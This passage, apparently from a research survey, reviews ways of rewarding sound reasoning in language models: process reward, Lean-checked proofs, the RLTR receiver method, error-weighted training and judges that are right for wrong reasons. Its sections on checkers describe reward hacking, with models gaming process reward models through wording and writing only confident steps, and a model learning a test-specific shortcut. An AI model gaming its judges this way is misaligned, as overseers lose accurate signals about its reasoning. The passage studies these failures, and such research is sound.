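| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
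| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

This experiment measures reasoning before and after outcome reward, unlike the counts of flawed positives in finished models. On GSM8K, outcome reward raised a small model's accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but its reasoning got worse in that the share of answers that matched it fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The share of correct arithmetic steps barely changed, from 63.8% to 65.8%. When the steps were rewarded as well, accuracy was 76.3%, 88.9% of answers matched the reasoning, and 90.5% of arithmetic steps were correct.

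But the models had only just learned this style of analysis from artificial examples, and the outcome reward did nothing to reinforce it. Quality may decline less when a model has developed the reasoning itself. Better claims also barely improved accuracy, so the models may have been choosing good moves in some other way and describing them more accurately.

### What machine-checked proofs settle

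In a formal proof language such as Lean, a program checks every inference and rejects any proof with an invalid step. Rewarding completed proofs therefore also rewards valid reasoning, and a proof that relies on a miracle step or an unchecked division by zero gets no reward.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. A person or program has to translate the original problem into that statement, and Lean cannot check whether the translation is right. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five sets of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. When one system translated ordinary answers into Lean and then proved them, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. A sound proof of the wrong statement differs from a right answer with unsound reasoning, but it limits how far formal checking can replace other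 judges. Formal checking also doesn't cover any informal reasoning that the model writes alongside the proof.

*LeanPRM* uses Lean to produce training data instead of the reward. A judge is trained on labels for steps that Lean has checked, and it then assesses proofs in ordinary language without Lean's help. These labels are better than another model's opinions would be, but the judge's verdicts are still predictions.

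*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes automatic checks outside mathematics. Each operation in a program has a specified kind of input and output, and the checker tests whether every step matches. This check needs no labels, but a step can produce the right kind of output and still be wrong.

A judge that reads proofs written in ordinary language can correctly reject a bad proof but cite a fault that isn't there. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system meant to verify its own mathematical reasoning, therefore adds a "meta-verifier" that penalises invented faults. Ding and colleagues' reward for locating the faulty step serves a similar purpose.

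### Handing the reasoning to another model

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, test reasoning by whether another model can use it. Their method, RLTR, cuts off a solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the first part to a second model, the receiver, which never changes. If the receiver goes on to reach the correct answer, the first model earns a reward:

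reward = 0.1 × (own answer correct) + 1.0 × (receiver's answer correct) + reward for format

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with a 3-billion-parameter receiver from the same family. Each cell shows the accuracy of a single answer, followed by the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers.

| Test | Before training | Outcome reward | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0% / 82.6% | 76.2% / 82.2% | 77.0% / 84.2% |
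| GSM8K | 89.1% / 93.3% | 89.4% / 92.9% | 92.0% / 94.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2% / 60.8% | 52.8% / 61.7% | 53.5% / 67.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% / 16.7% | 11.6% / 18.9% | 14.8% / 21.1% |

RLTR also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 2.5 times fewer steps, with about 7% more computation per step. But the gains depend on the models. Training Llama-3.1-8B with RLTR lowered single-answer accuracy from 50.0% to 45.0%, although it raised majority-vote accuracy from 59.8% to 63.4%. The Qwen model trained with a Llama receiver scored 74.0% and 82.0% on MATH-500, no better than with outcome reward. A receiver may follow the reasoning more easily when it is from the same family as the trained model, or the Llama receiver may just be worse at maths.

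RLTR is a cross-model check like D-BAT and DivDis, but it rewards agreement between models instead of disagreement. A flawed beginning can earn the full reward if both models rely on the same shortcut, or if the problem is easy enough for the receiver to solve whatever the beginning contains. Lee and colleagues measured answer accuracy and did not grade the steps, so their results don't show how often flawed beginnings are rewarded.

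### Looking for flaws among the errors

Process supervision has used the idea behind error sets from the start, concentrating effort where a model makes mistakes. Uesato and colleagues collected step labels only for problems where the majority answer was wrong. Lightman and colleagues showed their annotators "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. In their smaller experiments, selecting solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

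Like an error set of images, this approach largely misses flawed positives, because they have the right answer and annotators would rarely see them. The reward model had to learn about flaws from solutions with wrong answers and then recognise them in solutions with right ones. Ding and colleagues trained their judge only on solutions with correct answers, which targets this gap.

Error-based weighting also appears during reinforcement learning. F-GRPO applies it to whole questions, while Kim and colleagues apply it to parts of the reasoning. They track the model's average score μ_k on each kind of claim and give that kind the weight

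w_k ∝ e^((1 − μ_k)/T)

where T controls how uneven the weights are, and a minimum keeps any of them from vanishing. Claims that the model gets wrong most often count most. In models that had first imitated a million positions, this cut the error in claimed winning chances by 15% compared with fixed weights.

None of these methods uses influence functions to find the rollouts from which a model learned an unsound habit. Tiny influence scores would be less of an obstacle here than in supervised learning, because a rewarded rollout with flawed reasoning need not have a tiny score when other rollouts in its group failed. But the model keeps producing new rollouts as it changes, so there is no fixed training set to reweight. Adding up effects across checkpoints, as TracIn does, would suit this setting better than a formula that assumes training has reached a minimum.

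### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

A judge is itself a trained model, and it can learn shortcuts too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide which of two responses is better. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both correctly preferred the second response. The stronger model, o3, noted that the first response exceeded the limit, while o3-mini cited the second response's emojis and its heading, which merely claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters.

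To measure this, the researchers turned experts' explanations into checklists of separate reasons and asked each model for its own top five. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the experts' reasons that a model also gives, with each of its reasons matching at most one of theirs. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. A model's unmatched reasons may still be good, because it can notice a real fault that the experts left out. But o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, even though it chose correctly about as often.

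Training a judge only on its choices made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing, which was not in the training data. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then used the reward

reward = (match with the experts' reasons) × (1 if the choice is correct, otherwise 0)

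Consistency rose to 0.37, and to 0.25 on creative writing. A 14-billion-parameter judge also chose better on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, scoring 79.1% compared with 70.0% when it learned from choices alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the model learned to make choices that contradicted its reasons. The method needs explanations from human experts, which limits how far it can scale.

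Models that judge responses may be more prone to reaching right answers for wrong reasons than the models they assess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that models often pick the better of two responses while giving a faulty critique, since a guess is right half the time. It also reports that right answers with invalid reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, because a maths problem has many possible answers. Other studies find much higher rates, partly because they use harder problems and possibly also because their judges applied different standards.

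### Reasoning that only looks sound

An imperfect judge can still be useful if its errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* explains that random errors multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of bad responses accepted) − (share of good responses rejected)

The same algebra applies to judging the reasoning behind correct answers. Outcome reward accepts every flawed positive and rejects no sound solution, so J = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the reward carries no information about which correct answers have sound reasoning. In the study of miracle steps, Gemini's error rates were 3% and 17%, which gives J = 0.80. A judge with those error rates would weaken the signal by a fifth if its mistakes were random.

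A model can learn to trigger a checker's mistakes if they follow a pattern. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, and progress stalled. *Checking the Checkers* reports a case in which 43% of the reward that a model had gained from a process reward model disappeared when the researchers rephrased its solutions, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. In another case, a model trained on a process reward model's score fell from 71% to 31% accuracy on GSM8K.

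Judges can also become less accurate as training proceeds. One judge without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. A fixed judge of reasoning steps also lost accuracy during reinforcement learning. Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because language models make many of the same mistakes.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* concludes that learned judges of steps let models cheat in a way that checking final answers had prevented. Each of the main replies accepts part of this. Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for the reasoning by the reward for the choice, so good-looking reasons earn nothing when the choice is wrong. Kim and colleagues check claims with a program wherever the claims allow it. The rubric researchers suggest updating the judge along with the model, since theirs stayed fixed and might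 undervalue new but valid methods. However, multiplying the rewards doesn't stop a model that already gets the right answer from making its reasoning look better than it is, and programs can check only certain kinds of claim.

Even a perfect judge can evaluate only the reasoning the model writes. If the answer doesn't depend on that reasoning, a process reward can improve the text without changing how the model reaches its answers. The rewards that Yu and colleagues added address whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is valid, so a complete check would have to cover both.

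### Teaching reasons directly

Developers can also put reasons into the training material instead of judging the model's own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments of this kind on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

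Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, as would happen if the model had learned a shortcut specific to that test. But the training materials differed in more than whether they gave reasons, so the reasons may not explain the difference in results.
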